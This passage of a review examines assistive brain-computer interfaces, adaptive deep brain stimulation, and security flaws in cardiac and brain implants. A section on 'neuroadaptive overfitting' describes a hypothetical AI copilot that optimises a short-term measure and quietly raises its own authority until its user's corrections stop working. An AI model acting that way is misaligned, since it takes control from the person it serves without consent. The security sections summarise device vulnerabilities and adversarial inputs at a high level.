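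A short list of options can also make it hard to reject them all. In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026) had people direct robots in a simulated kitchen. In part of the task, participants chose between two actions by imagining a movement, which the system decoded from EEG. They could cancel a wrong choice by clenching their jaw, and the robot then automatically carried out the other action. This corrects decoding errors efficiently, but participants who changed their minds after the system registered a choice could not use the clench to reject both actions.

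### Decoding the goal once

Other systems decode what the user wants done and leave the steering to a robot. *NOIR 2.0* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Stanford system in which the user wears an EEG cap and looks at a screen where each object flickers at its own rate. The user selects an object by staring at it, imagines a movement to choose one of up to four skills, and then moves a cursor to show where the robot should act. The user clenches their jaw to confirm or reject each choice. This safeguard is important because the system decoded only 61% of skill choices correctly during the tasks.

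NOIR 2.0 also tries to spare the user from choosing each object and skill. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, proposes the next object and skill based on one earlier demonstration of the task. Its proposals were correct 83% of the time. With these predictions, the new system cut the time that the one healthy participant had to spend on a task by an average of 65% compared with the previous version. However, pouring tea took longer with the predictions (12.6 minutes) than without them (8.9 minutes). The method also relies on the user wanting to repeat what she did in the demonstration.

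*NI-ACT* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also tested this division of labour, using recordings from electrodes in the brains of monkeys that had made reaching movements. In the main test, the software condensed about one second of brain activity from around the cue to move into 128 numbers, which represented the goal and then stayed fixed. A second network, trained on 207 demonstrations of grasping, combined these numbers with two camera views and the positions of the robot's joints. Roughly twice a second, it used new camera images to plan the next 32 small steps.

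The researchers tested whether the brain signal chose the object. Three coloured cubes lay in three of seven possible directions, and any of them could be the target, so the cameras alone could not identify it. In 30 scenes, the simulated arm approached the intended cube every time and lifted it in 27. The researchers then substituted brain activity from a reach in another direction and changed nothing else. The arm never lifted the original target. In 16 of the swaps, the new activity pointed to a different cube, and the arm followed it in 13. Over a larger set of 132 scenes, the arm completed 81% of grasps when it received the 128 numbers and 69% when it received only a label for the direction.

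A single reading of the user's brain activity can be enough to specify a simple goal, but if the reading is wrong, the robot may smoothly pursue the wrong goal for the whole attempt. With continuous control, Li and colleagues point out, a bad estimate disturbs one stretch of the movement and the user can correct it. Continuous control is tiring, but it lets the user object at any moment, whereas after a single reading the user can object only if the designers have built a separate way to do it.

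Li and colleagues are clear about the limits of their study. No person or animal controlled the arm. The brain recordings and the robot demonstrations came from separate sources, linked only by direction, and the goal never changed partway through. They tested the main decoder on the same recording session it had learned from, so the study provides little evidence about the drift that makes implants need recalibration.

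A side result from the same study raises a further difficulty. When the decoder used neural activity from the half second before the signal to move, the arm approached the intended cube in 29 of 30 scenes and lifted it in 20. Reading a goal this early would make an assistive robot faster, but the robot would start toward that goal before its user had begun to act. People sometimes prepare an action and then decide against it. A short delay, or a cancel signal that doesn't depend on the decoder, would let them back out.

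### When assistance adapts to the wrong measure

Assistance may also change as people use it. Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, gives the name "neuroadaptive overfitting" to a way this could go wrong. The software adapts to improve a short-term measure, such as speed or reduced effort, and in doing so drifts away from what the user wants in the long run. The formal condition is:

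ΔP_proximal(a) > 0 while ΔG_durable(a) < 0

Changing the assistance can raise a short-term measure while reducing progress toward a longer-term goal that the user or a clinician has specified in advance. In rehabilitation, a robot that does more of the work can help a patient finish an exercise but deprive them of the effort needed to relearn the movement. Nagarajan applies the same idea to language completion, where the longer-term goal might be authorship, and to brain stimulation, where it might be lasting relief.

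The two inequalities would also hold for a copilot that someone set too strong on the first day, which Nagarajan calls over-assistance. Neuroadaptive overfitting also requires the assistance to change over repeated use in response to the user's brain signals, behaviour or acceptance of its help. The loss must also come from the assistance, not from poor decoding.

A test before release could catch a copilot that is too strong from the start, but one that adapts might pass the test and then become too strong in someone's home. For example, a copilot might raise α whenever its user makes fewer corrections. If she has a tiring week and lets some small errors go, α rises. Once it passes 0.5, her corrections may stop working, as in the earlier example, and she gives up making them. The software records the drop in corrections as success. She now has less control than she did a month ago, although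 no engineer has sent an update and she has not agreed to any change.

Nobody has shown that a BCI does this. Nagarajan's paper presents a framework and contains no new experimental data. The closest evidence it cites is a study of users and decoders that adapt to each other, in which changes in the decoder altered how hard people worked even when their performance barely changed. That result makes the idea plausible but doesn't show that anyone's lasting goals suffered.

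The framework leads to experiments that could settle the matter. Researchers could hold the decoded brain signals constant and vary only the assistance to isolate its effect. They could increase the assistance step by step and look for the point at which users stop feeling that the movement is theirs even though the task score is still rising. They could also withdraw it after some weeks to see what skill remains. Nagarajan also suggests comparing a fixed policy with one that maximises performance and one that accounts for uncertainty and the stakes. The last is the "Slow-Fast" design of the title, in which the software acts quickly when the user's intention is clear and little can go wrong, and otherwise offers alternatives, asks for confirmation or returns control.

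The hardest part may be choosing G, the goal that the software protects. A clinician might want a patient to keep practising when the patient wants to stop for lunch. If the software protects the clinician's goal, the patient can lose control to the safeguard as well as to the copilot.

### How much help people want

Many users may prefer more assistance. Steering an arm through a noisy decoder is exhausting, and a person who relies on a carer to lift a cup already has someone else controlling its movement. If she wants the drink more than she wants practice at steering the arm, a copilot that does nearly everything serves her well. Nagarajan accepts that some users may deliberately put speed or autonomy ahead of fine control.

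The kitchen study by Douglas and colleagues offers some support. Thirty healthy adults worked in pairs, each directing a simulated robot at three levels of automation to serve themselves a food and a drink that the researchers had assigned.

| Level | What the user did | What happened if the robot fumbled an object |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assisted teleoperation | Steered the robot by gaze and chose each object and action | The user had to give the command again |
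| Shared autonomy | Picked a destination by gaze and chose each object and action | The robot retried once, and then the user had to give the command again |
| Full automation | Picked a food and a drink | The robot retried until it succeeded or time ran out |

Participants generally preferred full automation. They rated it as less work and easier to use than either shared autonomy or assisted teleoperation, and both differences were statistically significant. They rated shared autonomy as easier to use than assisted teleoperation, but no less work.

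The results on sense of agency, the feeling of causing one's own actions, are much less clear. The level of automation had an overall effect on how much control people felt they had (p = 0.046), but no two levels differed significantly after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The closest result was a higher score for shared autonomy than for full automation (p = 0.065). Feelings of helplessness did not vary significantly. Nagarajan cites the study as showing that shared autonomy can better preserve agency, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

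The preference for full automation also needs careful interpretation. As the table shows, the levels differed in who dealt with the robot's failures as well as in who steered, so some of the extra work at the lower levels came from repeating commands after the robot failed. Full automation also worked only because the meals and the sequence of actions were fixed beforehand, so participants never experienced it when they wanted something else. Healthy volunteers who use the robot only during a study may also value control differently from people who would live with it.

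*Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* cites work in which highly autonomous systems outperformed direct brain control, yet users preferred to have more control. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* describes an experiment by Coyle and colleagues in which a computer helped people point with an ordinary mouse. Participants estimated the time between their click and a tone, because people tend to perceive that gap as shorter when they feel they caused the sound. This effect persisted with mild assistance but weakened significantly with medium and high assistance.

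Assistance may have reduced mouse users' sense of control because a mouse already works well without help. According to *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses*, people controlling a system with unpredictable delays or other disturbances report more agency when assistance improves their performance, even if they know about the assistance. The effect may disappear when they already feel firmly in control. A noisy EEG decoder is much more like these unreliable systems than like a mouse, so a copilot could easily make its user feel more in control.

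That would be welcome, but it makes the feeling poor evidence of who is steering. When people judge their control largely by whether things turned out well, a user will feel in control with a copilot that usually guesses right, even at a high α. She may not discover how little she controls until she wants something unusual. She could find out sooner from a log of how often the AI's command differed from hers and which one the arm followed.

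She would also need a realistic way to turn the assistance down. The paralysed man in the UCLA study could not finish the block task without the copilot, so an off switch would have been of little use to him. An adjustable α would let someone in his position keep enough help to move the blocks and still overrule the copilot.

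## Adaptive deep brain stimulation and targets set by clinicians

The user of a cursor or a robotic arm can see it move the wrong way. In adaptive deep brain stimulation, software reads a signal from the brain and adjusts the electric current delivered to it. If the software has the wrong target, the patient may notice only that she is slurring her words or feels flat, both of which Parkinson's disease can also cause.

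Deep brain stimulation (DBS) is the most common surgical treatment for Parkinson's. Surgeons place thin leads in one of two small structures that help regulate movement, the subthalamic nucleus or the internal globus pallidus. Wires under the skin connect the leads to a battery-powered neurostimulator, usually in the chest. Conventional DBS delivers the same current all day, but symptoms vary, partly because most patients also take the drug levodopa. They become slow and stiff as a dose wears off ("off" time), and at other times the drug can cause involuntary movements (dyskinesia). Adaptive DBS is meant to adjust the stimulation as symptoms change.

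The FDA approved Medtronic's adaptive system in February 2025, and Medtronic (2025) advertised it as the largest commercial launch of BCI technology ever. More than 40,000 people already had the company's Percept neurostimulators, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA approves Medtronic's adaptive deep-brain stimulator for Parkinson's disease*, though not all of them have Parkinson's or a usable brain signal. Patients with both do not need a new implant. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025) explains that Medtronic had built the adaptive feature into the Percept and left it disabled, so clinicians could turn it on once they had new software for their programming device.

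### The control loop

The leads that deliver the current also pick up the combined electrical activity of nearby neurons. The neurostimulator measures the strength of one rhythm in this activity, at a frequency between 8 and 30 cycles per second, a range that is mostly the beta band. The handbook chapter *Translational prospectives for deep brain stimulation and low-intensity focused ultrasound neuromodulation* explains that beta is a useful proxy because it accompanies slowness and rigidity, and because both medication and effective stimulation suppress it as movement improves.

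In the dual-threshold mode, the clinician sets an upper and a lower threshold for the rhythm, and an upper and a lower limit for the current. The neurostimulator then follows three rules:

- Rhythm above the upper threshold: raise the current, but not past its upper limit.
- Rhythm between the thresholds: hold the current where it is.
- Rhythm below the lower threshold: reduce the current, but not past its lower limit.

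Suppose a patient's current can range from 2.1 to 3.0 milliamps (mA), the average limits in Medtronic's trial, and takes 2.5 minutes to climb the whole range and 5 minutes to come down. When her morning tablet wears off, beta rises past the upper threshold and the current climbs by 0.36 mA a minute. After a minute and a half, beta has dropped back between the thresholds and the current holds at 2.64 mA. When her next tablet takes effect, beta falls below the lower threshold and the current returns to 2.1 mA over three minutes.

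In the single-threshold mode, the current rises whenever the beta rhythm is above the threshold and falls whenever it is below, with no holding zone. Each change typically takes a quarter of a second, so the current can respond to brief bursts of beta as well as to the slow cycle of medication.

Both modes of the approved system compare a measurement with one or two thresholds, and neither uses AI. The system has no learned model of the patient and doesn't change its own thresholds, so it can't develop neuroadaptive overfitting, as a learning copilot might. But it will still adjust stimulation to meet a badly chosen target.

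The adaptive mode can also follow the wrong signal. In patients with two neurostimulators, one for each side of the brain, a Percept could pick up the other device's stimulation and adjust the current in response to that instead of brain activity. The label therefore rules out the adaptive mode for anyone with more than one neurostimulator.

### Who sets each value

The FDA summary lists the values a clinician can adjust, and Medtronic's *Percept™ PC Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) patient handbook* describes what patients can do with the handset they take home.

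| Setting | Medtronic | Clinician | Patient at home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rhythm to track | Allows 8–30 cycles per second | Picks the band | No control |
| Thresholds | Allows 0.55–400 microvolts | Sets one or two | No control |
| Limits on the current | Allows 0–25.5 mA | Sets the upper and lower limit | No control |
| Speed of adjustment | Allows 250 milliseconds to 30 minutes and supplies a default | Keeps or changes the default | No control |
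| Adaptive mode | Built the rule into the implant | Enables it | Can pause and resume it |
| Stimulation in general | Built the handset and its app | Creates preset "groups" and decides whether the patient may adjust the level | Can turn it off, and can change group or level if the clinician allows it |

Clinicians formally have the most control, but they often keep the manufacturer's defaults. In the dual-threshold mode, they kept the default rate for increasing the current on 72% of leads and the default rate for decreasing it on 73%, so Medtronic had chosen how quickly the current changed for many patients.

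The pause button is a better safeguard than anything the UCLA copilot offered its paralysed user. Pausing returns the patient to a fixed current programmed by the clinician, so she can refuse the adaptive mode and still be treated. The button is on a separate handset, so she can use it even if the brain signal fails. The FDA lists DBS as unsuitable for people who can't operate the handset and have nobody to do it for them.

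Turning stimulation off altogether is riskier. The handbook warns that symptoms may return, which for some people can be a medical emergency. Medtronic's *BrainSense™ Adaptive DBS (aDBS)*, an overview for clinicians, says symptoms can be worse after an abrupt stop than they were before surgery.

### The ADAPT-PD trial

Medtronic's evidence for approval came from ADAPT-PD, a trial at ten centres in the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and France. All participants already had a Percept and were stable on continuous stimulation. They first spent about a month on their usual settings. Clinicians then took up to two months to set up both adaptive modes, and participants who found both acceptable used each for 30 days in random order.

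The main group began with 68 people, of whom 45 reached the comparison. Forty used the dual-threshold mode and 35 the single-threshold mode. Every half hour for at least three days, they recorded in a diary whether they were asleep, "off", or "on", and if "on", whether they had troublesome dyskinesia.

| Change from continuous stimulation | Dual threshold | Single threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "On" time without troublesome dyskinesia | +1.3 hours a day | +0.6 hours a day |
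| "Off" time | −1.6 hours a day | −0.7 hours a day |
| Participants who met the trial's definition of success | 91% | 79% |
| Preferred the adaptive mode | 70% | 67% |
| Preferred continuous stimulation | 10% | 21% |

The success rates rely on a lenient definition of success and leave out some participants. Participants counted as successes unless they lost two or more hours of good "on" time a day, although the FDA treats a gain of one hour as clinically significant. The two-hour margin was a late change, made after the FDA found a statistical flaw in the original definition. The rates also exclude people who tried a mode and found it unacceptable. Including them lowers the rates to 79% for dual threshold and 64% for single threshold.

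The extra good hours are more encouraging, but participants knew when they were on the adaptive mode and always tried it second, so hope or the passage of time could account for some of the improvement. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025), the published report of the trial, concludes that the treatment was "tolerable, effective, and safe". The FDA was more cautious. It approved the feature as an option for carefully selected patients and found that the trial could not show it to be better than continuous stimulation.

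Medtronic's overview for clinicians also highlights that 98% of patients preferred adaptive DBS. That figure is the share (44 of 45) who chose to stay on it for the long-term follow-up, when the alternative was to leave the study. When patients were asked directly in the trial which mode they preferred, about two thirds chose adaptive.

During setup, 39 of 70 people had at least one stimulation-related side effect, mostly worse Parkinson's symptoms or dyskinesia. During the comparison, 17 of 60 did. Reprogramming, changing modes or pausing the adaptive therapy resolved most of these side effects. Late in the study, one person had a fall and a spinal fracture, which the FDA summary lists as both serious and device-related.

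### Letting patients name the symptom

A much smaller study started from the symptom that each patient said bothered him most. Oehrn, Cernera and colleagues (2024), in *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation versus conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease*, recruited four men who still had troublesome symptoms. According to PsyPost, the symptoms they named ranged from involuntary movements to difficulty starting a movement.

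The *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* describe how the researchers then used machine learning to look for a brain signal that tracked each man's symptoms. They found a gamma rhythm at about 65 cycles per second, half the stimulation frequency, that was strong when medication was working. Their algorithm therefore did the opposite of Medtronic's, lowering the current when the rhythm was strong and raising it when the rhythm was weak. Machine learning helped to choose the signal, which is a separate task from setting the current from moment to moment.

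Each man received adaptive and standard stimulation in random order, without being told which was which. Adaptive stimulation roughly halved the time they spent with their most bothersome symptom and improved their quality of life. The blinding and the carefully optimised standard settings make this a fairer comparison than ADAPT-PD's. But the trial had only four participants, all men. The NIH's *Personalized deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* calls for larger and more diverse trials and for a system that is easier to program. The published abstract gives no count of side effects, and four people would be too few to detect a rare one.

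In ADAPT-PD, patients judged whether their dyskinesia was troublesome, but everyone had the same main outcome and the same kind of signal. In the study by Oehrn and colleagues, patients chose which symptom to treat, and the researchers chose how to treat it. The patients were choosing among movement problems, so someone whose main complaint was that others couldn't understand his speech might not have had that option.

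### A target that the patient would not choose

A hypothetical patient, a retired teacher, reads to her grandchildren every evening. More current from her deep brain stimulation (DBS) device makes her less stiff but also makes her speech less clear. Speech disorders are a known risk of DBS.

| Current | Beta rhythm | Stiffness, from 0 to 10 | Words a listener understands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
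| 2.2 mA | 2.4 microvolts | 6 | 95% |
| 2.6 mA | 2.0 microvolts | 4 | 91% |
| 3.0 mA | 1.7 microvolts | 3 | 78% |

Her clinician has set the upper beta threshold at 1.8 microvolts and the upper current limit at 3.0 mA. Her beta is too high at 2.2 mA and still too high at 2.6 mA, so the device keeps raising the current until beta drops below 1.8 microvolts, at close to 3.0 mA. At that current, the device meets the clinician's target, but the grandchildren miss about one word in five.

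The first increase in current relieves two points of stiffness and lowers intelligibility by four percentage points, or two for each point of relief. The second relieves one more point and lowers intelligibility by another thirteen. If the teacher would give up at most five percentage points for a point of relief, she is best off at 2.6 mA. A furniture maker who works alone might willingly give up fifteen, in which case he is best off at 3.0 mA. The two could have identical beta readings at every level of current, so a rule that depends only on beta can't suit both unless someone gives it different settings for each.

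Her clinician could easily raise the upper threshold to 2.1 microvolts or cap the current at 2.6 mA. With the cap, beta would stay above target whenever her medication wore off, and a clinician who looked only at the recordings might conclude that she needed more current. She can't make either change herself. If she pauses the adaptive mode before story time, she gets the fixed current her clinician chose, which may be no better for her speech.

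It is hard to say how often real patients face this trade-off. In ADAPT-PD's dual-threshold mode, scores on a questionnaire about voice problems at their worst changed by an average of 0.1 points, but individual changes ranged from −44 to +52. Some of that range is surely ordinary month-to-month variation, and the trial did not establish that stimulation caused the rest. Still, the average could be near zero even if stimulation harmed some patients' voices and helped others.

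Adaptive stimulation could also benefit speech, because it lowers the current when the patient needs less. *Adaptive deep brain stimulation as advanced Parkinson's disease treatment (ADAPT study)*, the plan for a separate crossover trial of 12 patients, cites early studies in which adaptive stimulation reduced side effects.

In the trial's design, raters score speech separately from movement, without knowing which kind of stimulation the patient was receiving. Without separate scores, researchers could not tell whether patients were gaining in one at the expense of the other.

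### Mood, impulses and sense of self

Current in these parts of the brain can affect more than movement. The FDA summary lists depression, suicidal thoughts, anxiety, aggression, apathy, euphoria and disinhibition among the possible effects of both adaptive and continuous DBS. The Medtronic handbook warns patients that people treated for Parkinson's have reported new or worse depression, and that there have been suicides. These warnings show that such things have happened to people with DBS, but not how often, or whether the stimulation or the disease caused them.

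ADAPT-PD recorded few psychiatric problems that its investigators linked to stimulation. Apart from insomnia, there was one case each of apathy, slowed thinking, depressed mood and impulse-control disorder, which occurred before the adaptive phase. Nobody reported suicidal thoughts. This is somewhat reassuring, but seeing no cases among the 70 people who began adaptive setup is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

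The trial was also poorly suited to detecting such changes. It excluded people with more severe depression, and everyone in it was already doing well on DBS, so people who had reacted badly to stimulation were unlikely to be included. It used three of the four parts of the standard Parkinson's rating scale, omitting the one that covers mood, hallucinations and compulsive behaviour. A quality-of-life questionnaire covered emotional well-being, but no outcome measured personality or whether people still felt like themselves.

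Clinicians and ethicists disagree about how common such changes are. Those who consider them a serious problem rely largely on interviews in which patients or their partners say the patient no longer feels or acts the same. Sceptics reply that the samples are small and usually lack a comparison group, and that Parkinson's and its drugs can alter mood and impulse control without stimulation. The two sides also disagree about what counts as a change. A man who becomes more outgoing once his tremor is under control may say he is himself again, while his wife says he has changed. Interviewing both partners before and after surgery, and over the same period interviewing couples in which the patient stays on medication alone, would do more to resolve the disagreement than further case reports.

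Because adaptive stimulation varies the current through the day, a patient may not connect a change in mood with the stimulation. Clinicians can add buttons to the patient's handset for events such as taking a tablet, and the app saves the therapy settings whenever the patient presses one. A button for "not myself" or "slurred speech" would let the patient and clinician check whether these episodes coincide with high current.

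### How much control patients should have

One argument for leaving the targets to clinicians is that somebody has to set a safe range, because the Percept's software accepts current limits of up to 25.5 mA, more than eight times the average upper limit in the trial. That range also matters if a stranger gains access to the settings. Another argument is that finding good values takes skill. Setting up both adaptive modes took an average of about four visits, according to Medtronic, and more than half of the participants had side effects during setup.

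Stimulation may also affect the judgement of the patient adjusting it. A patient made euphoric by stimulation may see no reason to turn it down, and one made apathetic may not bother to. A clinician, or a relative who knows the patient well, can notice changes that the patient misses. This seems to me the strongest reason against giving patients unlimited control of their stimulation, and it doesn't apply to interfaces that only move a cursor.

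Clinicians see a patient for a few hours a year and depend on her account of the rest. ADAPT-PD tried to supplement patients' diaries with a movement sensor worn on the wrist, but its scores did not correlate with the trial's standard measures. Clinical expertise is also unsettled. Busch, Kaplan and colleagues (2025), in *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, describe the benefits of adaptive DBS and the strategies for programming it as "poorly understood". Clinicians also cannot learn from neurology how much stiffness a teacher would accept in order to read aloud.

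Patients could have more say without access to the thresholds. The software already lets clinicians create groups of settings for patients to choose from, and ADAPT-PD participants sometimes changed groups within an adaptive mode. The teacher's clinician could give her one group that caps the current at 2.6 mA for the evening and another that allows 3.0 mA for a morning walk, after checking that both are safe. She would decide when speech matters more than stiffness. In case her judgement is impaired, the clinician could let her switch to the lower cap at any time but review how often she uses the higher one.

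## Security failures in implanted heart devices and their lessons for brain implants

The clinician's programmer sets the limits on the teacher's stimulator, and anyone else who gained control of that programmer could change them. Nobody has publicly confirmed an attack on a brain implant. Most of the evidence about how this kind of control can fail and what it takes to repair it comes from pacemakers, which keep the heart from beating too slowly, and implanted defibrillators, which shock it out of a dangerous rhythm.

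Heart devices have most of the same parts as a brain stimulator: an implant, a clinician's programmer, equipment in the patient's home and a way to update the software. They are also far better documented. The FDA's *Cybersecurity* page lists five alerts about implanted heart devices, dated between January 2017 and March 2019, and none specifically about brain implants. Doctors have since installed security updates on about 406,000 heart implants, and the manufacturer counted the complications. Speech and movement decoders have had too few users to produce comparable figures.

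### Medtronic's update network

Medtronic, which makes the Percept brain stimulator, also supplies clinics with two devices for testing and adjusting heart implants, the CareLink 2090 and CareLink Encore programmers. Until October 2018, clinics could update these programmers by plugging in a USB device or by downloading the software from the company's worldwide Software Distribution Network.

Billy Rios and Jonathan Butts, researchers at the security firm WhiteScope, found weaknesses in the download route. According to Medtronic's *CareLink™ 2090 and CareLink Encore™ 29901 programmers* (2018), an attacker might have been able to load non-Medtronic software onto a programmer. The company published a first bulletin on 27 February 2018 and an update in June. It then reviewed the flaws again with the FDA and the two researchers, and this time concluded that an attacker could exploit some of them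 remotely, possibly harming patients. On 11 October, 226 days after the first bulletin, it blocked the programmers' access to the network.

*FDA Warns of Cyber Vulnerability in Medtronic Implantable Cardiac Devices* (Brennan, 2018) quotes the FDA's finding that an unauthorised person could change the device programmer, or the implant itself, during surgery or at a follow-up visit. The patient would have been in a familiar clinic, with her own doctor using the usual equipment, so neither would have had much reason to suspect anything. The weak point was the network Medtronic ran to deliver updates, including security fixes, to its programmers.

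The FDA approved a crude remedy that blocked the programmers from the network. Medtronic's *Urgent Field Safety Notice Software Distribution Network & Associated Programmers* (2018) told clinics that company representatives would bring all future software on a USB device. It asked clinics to keep the programmers under their control at all times and advised against replacing anyone's implant as a precaution. The company had received no reports of an attack or of harm to a patient.

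Clinics could manage without the network because the programmers did not need the internet to adjust an implant. The shutdown took up staff time and probably delayed repairs, since someone now had to carry each one to the clinic. It lasted nearly 16 months, until Medtronic had fixed the flaws and reopened the network on 30 January 2020.

In March 2019, Medtronic disclosed a second problem, in the radio link between its programmers and some of its implanted defibrillators. The FDA advised patients and doctors to keep using the devices. A year later, Medtronic told customers in its *Urgent Field Safety Notice Software Distribution Network & Associated Programmers Software Update* (2020) that the programmer updates for this problem were still to come.

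Flaws on a company's own servers can be much easier to fix. Medtronic (2025) reports taking a test version of its remote monitoring network for heart devices to a security conference, where outside researchers found four flaws. The company fixed them centrally that December, and clinics did not have to do anything. This is probably the right arrangement for a security repair, but it also means that a company can change a central system without a clinic or patient having to approve the change.

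### Abbott's pacemaker correction

Abbott's security flaws were in the implants themselves. *Abbott Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers for Cybersecurity Patch* (Mezher, 2017) traces their disclosure to a 2016 report by Muddy Waters, which drew on research by the security firm MedSec. Muddy Waters had a financial interest in causing alarm because it was a short-seller, an investor that profits when a company's shares fall, but the FDA reviewed the flaws and confirmed them. The devices came from St. Jude Medical, which Abbott bought in January 2017. Abbott repaired the patients' home transmitters within days of the purchase and began patching the pacemakers that August.

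CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), an advisory from the US government's cybersecurity agency, reports that an attacker could have changed a pacemaker's settings, sent it commands or run down its battery. The attacker would have needed to be highly skilled and close enough to the patient to reach the pacemaker by radio.

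About 465,000 people in the United States had an affected pacemaker. The FDA's notice, reproduced in CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears*, classed the firmware update as a recall, although no pacemakers had to be removed. Patients went to a clinic, where a health worker installed the update, which required authorisation from any device trying to communicate with the pacemaker. The installation took about three minutes, during which the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at a steady 67 beats per minute.

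Abbott (2017) published the malfunction rates from its earlier firmware updates. Applied to all 465,000 pacemakers, they give these totals:

| Malfunction | Published rate | Expected cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incomplete update, after which the pacemaker reloads its old firmware | 0.161% | About 749 |
| Loss of the patient's settings | 0.023% | About 107 |
| Complete loss of function | 0.003% | About 14 |

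Most of these malfunctions would do little damage. A pacemaker that reloads its old firmware leaves the patient about where she started, and a clinic that has saved her settings can restore them. The 14 complete failures are more serious, particularly for patients whose hearts depend on pacing.

No patient was known to have been harmed by an attack, so doctors had to weigh the update's small, measured risk against a risk of attack that nobody could measure. If the update removes the risk of attack, an attack would do as much harm as a complete failure, and lesser malfunctions don't matter, then the update is worth having when a patient's chance of a harmful attack over the pacemaker's remaining life is above 0.003%, or about 1 in 33,000. That is about 14 harmful attacks across all the patients. The lack of known harm was a poor guide to future risk, because researchers had already demonstrated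 the flaws in public, and if somebody had released a working tool, the danger could have risen for every unprotected patient at once.

The balance also differs between patients. Someone with an old pacemaker will soon get a new one with the firmware already installed. Someone who depends on pacing has more to lose from both a failed update and an attack. The FDA therefore left the decision to patients and their doctors and asked them to discuss it at the next scheduled visit, considering the patient's dependence on pacing, the age of the device and the patient's preference. For patients who depend on pacing, it suggested doing the update in a facility with temporary pacing and a replacement pacemaker at hand, where a pacemaker failure would do much less harm than at home.

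Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019) reports that 0.032% of more than 406,000 updates worldwide, or about 130, led to complications. The figures include defibrillators because Abbott had by then extended the correction to 11 families of them (Mulero, 2018, *Abbott Extends Cybersecurity Patch to Implantable Defibrillators*). In roughly 80 cases the patient felt discomfort from the backup pacing, and in nearly 30 the patient suffered a minor harm such as dizziness. About 16 needed more surgery. Abbott attributed the operations on defibrillators to an existing hardware fault, and those on pacemakers to doctors' discretion or particular circumstances.

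These results can't be compared directly with the forecast, because a pacemaker that reloads its old firmware counts as a malfunction but not as a complication. But the two are close on the most serious outcome, complete failure, for which the published rate would give 12 cases in 406,000 updates.

Uptake was the larger disappointment. By 2019, Abbott and the FDA were recommending the update for all eligible patients, yet only about a quarter of active Abbott devices had received it. If the 406,000 updated devices were a quarter of the total, about 1.2 million had not been updated, though some of those were presumably newer devices sold with the firmware already installed. Abbott did not report how many patients had declined the update and how many had never been offered it, so the low uptake could reflect patients' choices or a slow method of delivery.

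The firmware update left patients with a fair amount of control over their pacemakers. They had to be present for it, so they would almost certainly know about it. They could also refuse it, and their pacemakers would keep working as before. It is less clear whether they could choose to return to the old firmware afterwards, since Abbott listed that only as a result of a failed update.

### From brainjacking to the Yale assessment

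*Brainjacking*, a 2016 paper by Pycroft, Boccard and colleagues, gave that name to the unauthorised control of an electronic brain implant. Most of them worked at Oxford Functional Neurosurgery, a hospital research group, and they focused on deep brain stimulation, which more than 100,000 people had already received. They thought the risk was small but real, and found no evidence that anyone had ever attempted such an attack. The Oxford group also worked with the security company Kaspersky Lab to examine the software that manages these stimulators. Verdict reported that they found potential risks, such as unencrypted data transfers.

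Newer brain implants give an intruder more to change because they can accept new software after surgery. In *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues at Yale (2025) assessed these implants using a hypothetical threat model. They imagined a typical patient with a wireless implant and sorted the threats by the access an attacker would need: to the hardware itself, to a paired phone or computer, to the same local network, or only to the internet.

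Schroder and colleagues ranked remote threats above physical ones, mainly because the hardware is inside the patient's head. That seems right for the implant, though it is a judgement, since their model contains no attack rates. The ranking fits the rest of the system less well, because the phone or computer beside a paralysed user is within reach of carers, relatives and visiting engineers, and she may be unable to stop them from picking it up. Schroder and colleagues do include this kind of access, and they warn that older medical devices treat anyone who can connect as authorised.

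Some of their claims are too strong. They mark malicious updates and unauthorised changes to settings as risks unique to BCIs, but the Medtronic and Abbott flaws exposed heart patients to the same risks. They also describe an attack on millions of users that could paralyse critical infrastructure, although Neuralink has had only a few dozen participants. They are more persuasive about how a fault could affect one person. Someone whose BCI stops working may need surgery, and a BCI that produces speech could add or omit words.

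Most of their recommendations have a counterpart in the heart cases:

| Area | What Schroder and colleagues recommend | Counterpart in heart devices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Updates | A non-surgical route, checks at download, transfer and installation, and automatic recovery from failure | Medtronic's network left room for software from outsiders; Abbott's pacemakers could reload their old firmware |
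| Authentication | Separate logins for viewing and for changing settings, which the patient can reset or block | Abbott's update made other devices prove their authorisation |
| Connectivity | A way for the patient to turn network connections off and remove trusted devices | Medtronic's programmers could adjust implants without the internet |
| Encryption | Encryption of all data going to or from the implant | Abbott's update stopped two pacemaker models from sending patient information unencrypted |

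Another recommendation has no such counterpart. Schroder and colleagues worry about adversarial inputs, which are signals that someone has altered to mislead a decoder's AI. They want developers to train decoders to withstand these inputs and to add software that stops making decisions when it detects one and prompts the user for instructions. This is a sensible precaution for a robotic arm, but each false alarm in a speech decoder would silence the user, who would then have to respond to the prompt without the decoder. Developers would need to know how often false alarms occur in ten hours of ordinary use, and Schroder and colleagues tested no such system.

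### Attacks and warnings so far

No attack on a brain implant has been confirmed, and the FDA knows of no injury or death from a cybersecurity incident in any of the cases on its list, and no deliberate targeting of a device in clinical use. This is only partly reassuring. Pycroft and colleagues noted that implants fail fairly often for ordinary reasons and that clinicians rarely run diagnostics on one that has failed. An attack could therefore be mistaken for a fault. Decoders have also had so few users that an attacker with ordinary motives would have had little reason to target them.

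Warnings continue to appear. CISA's *Medtronic MyCareLink Patient Monitor* (2025) reported flaws that could let someone manipulate a home monitor. Two advisories from August 2026 concern nervous-system stimulators, though both devices are worn, not implanted.

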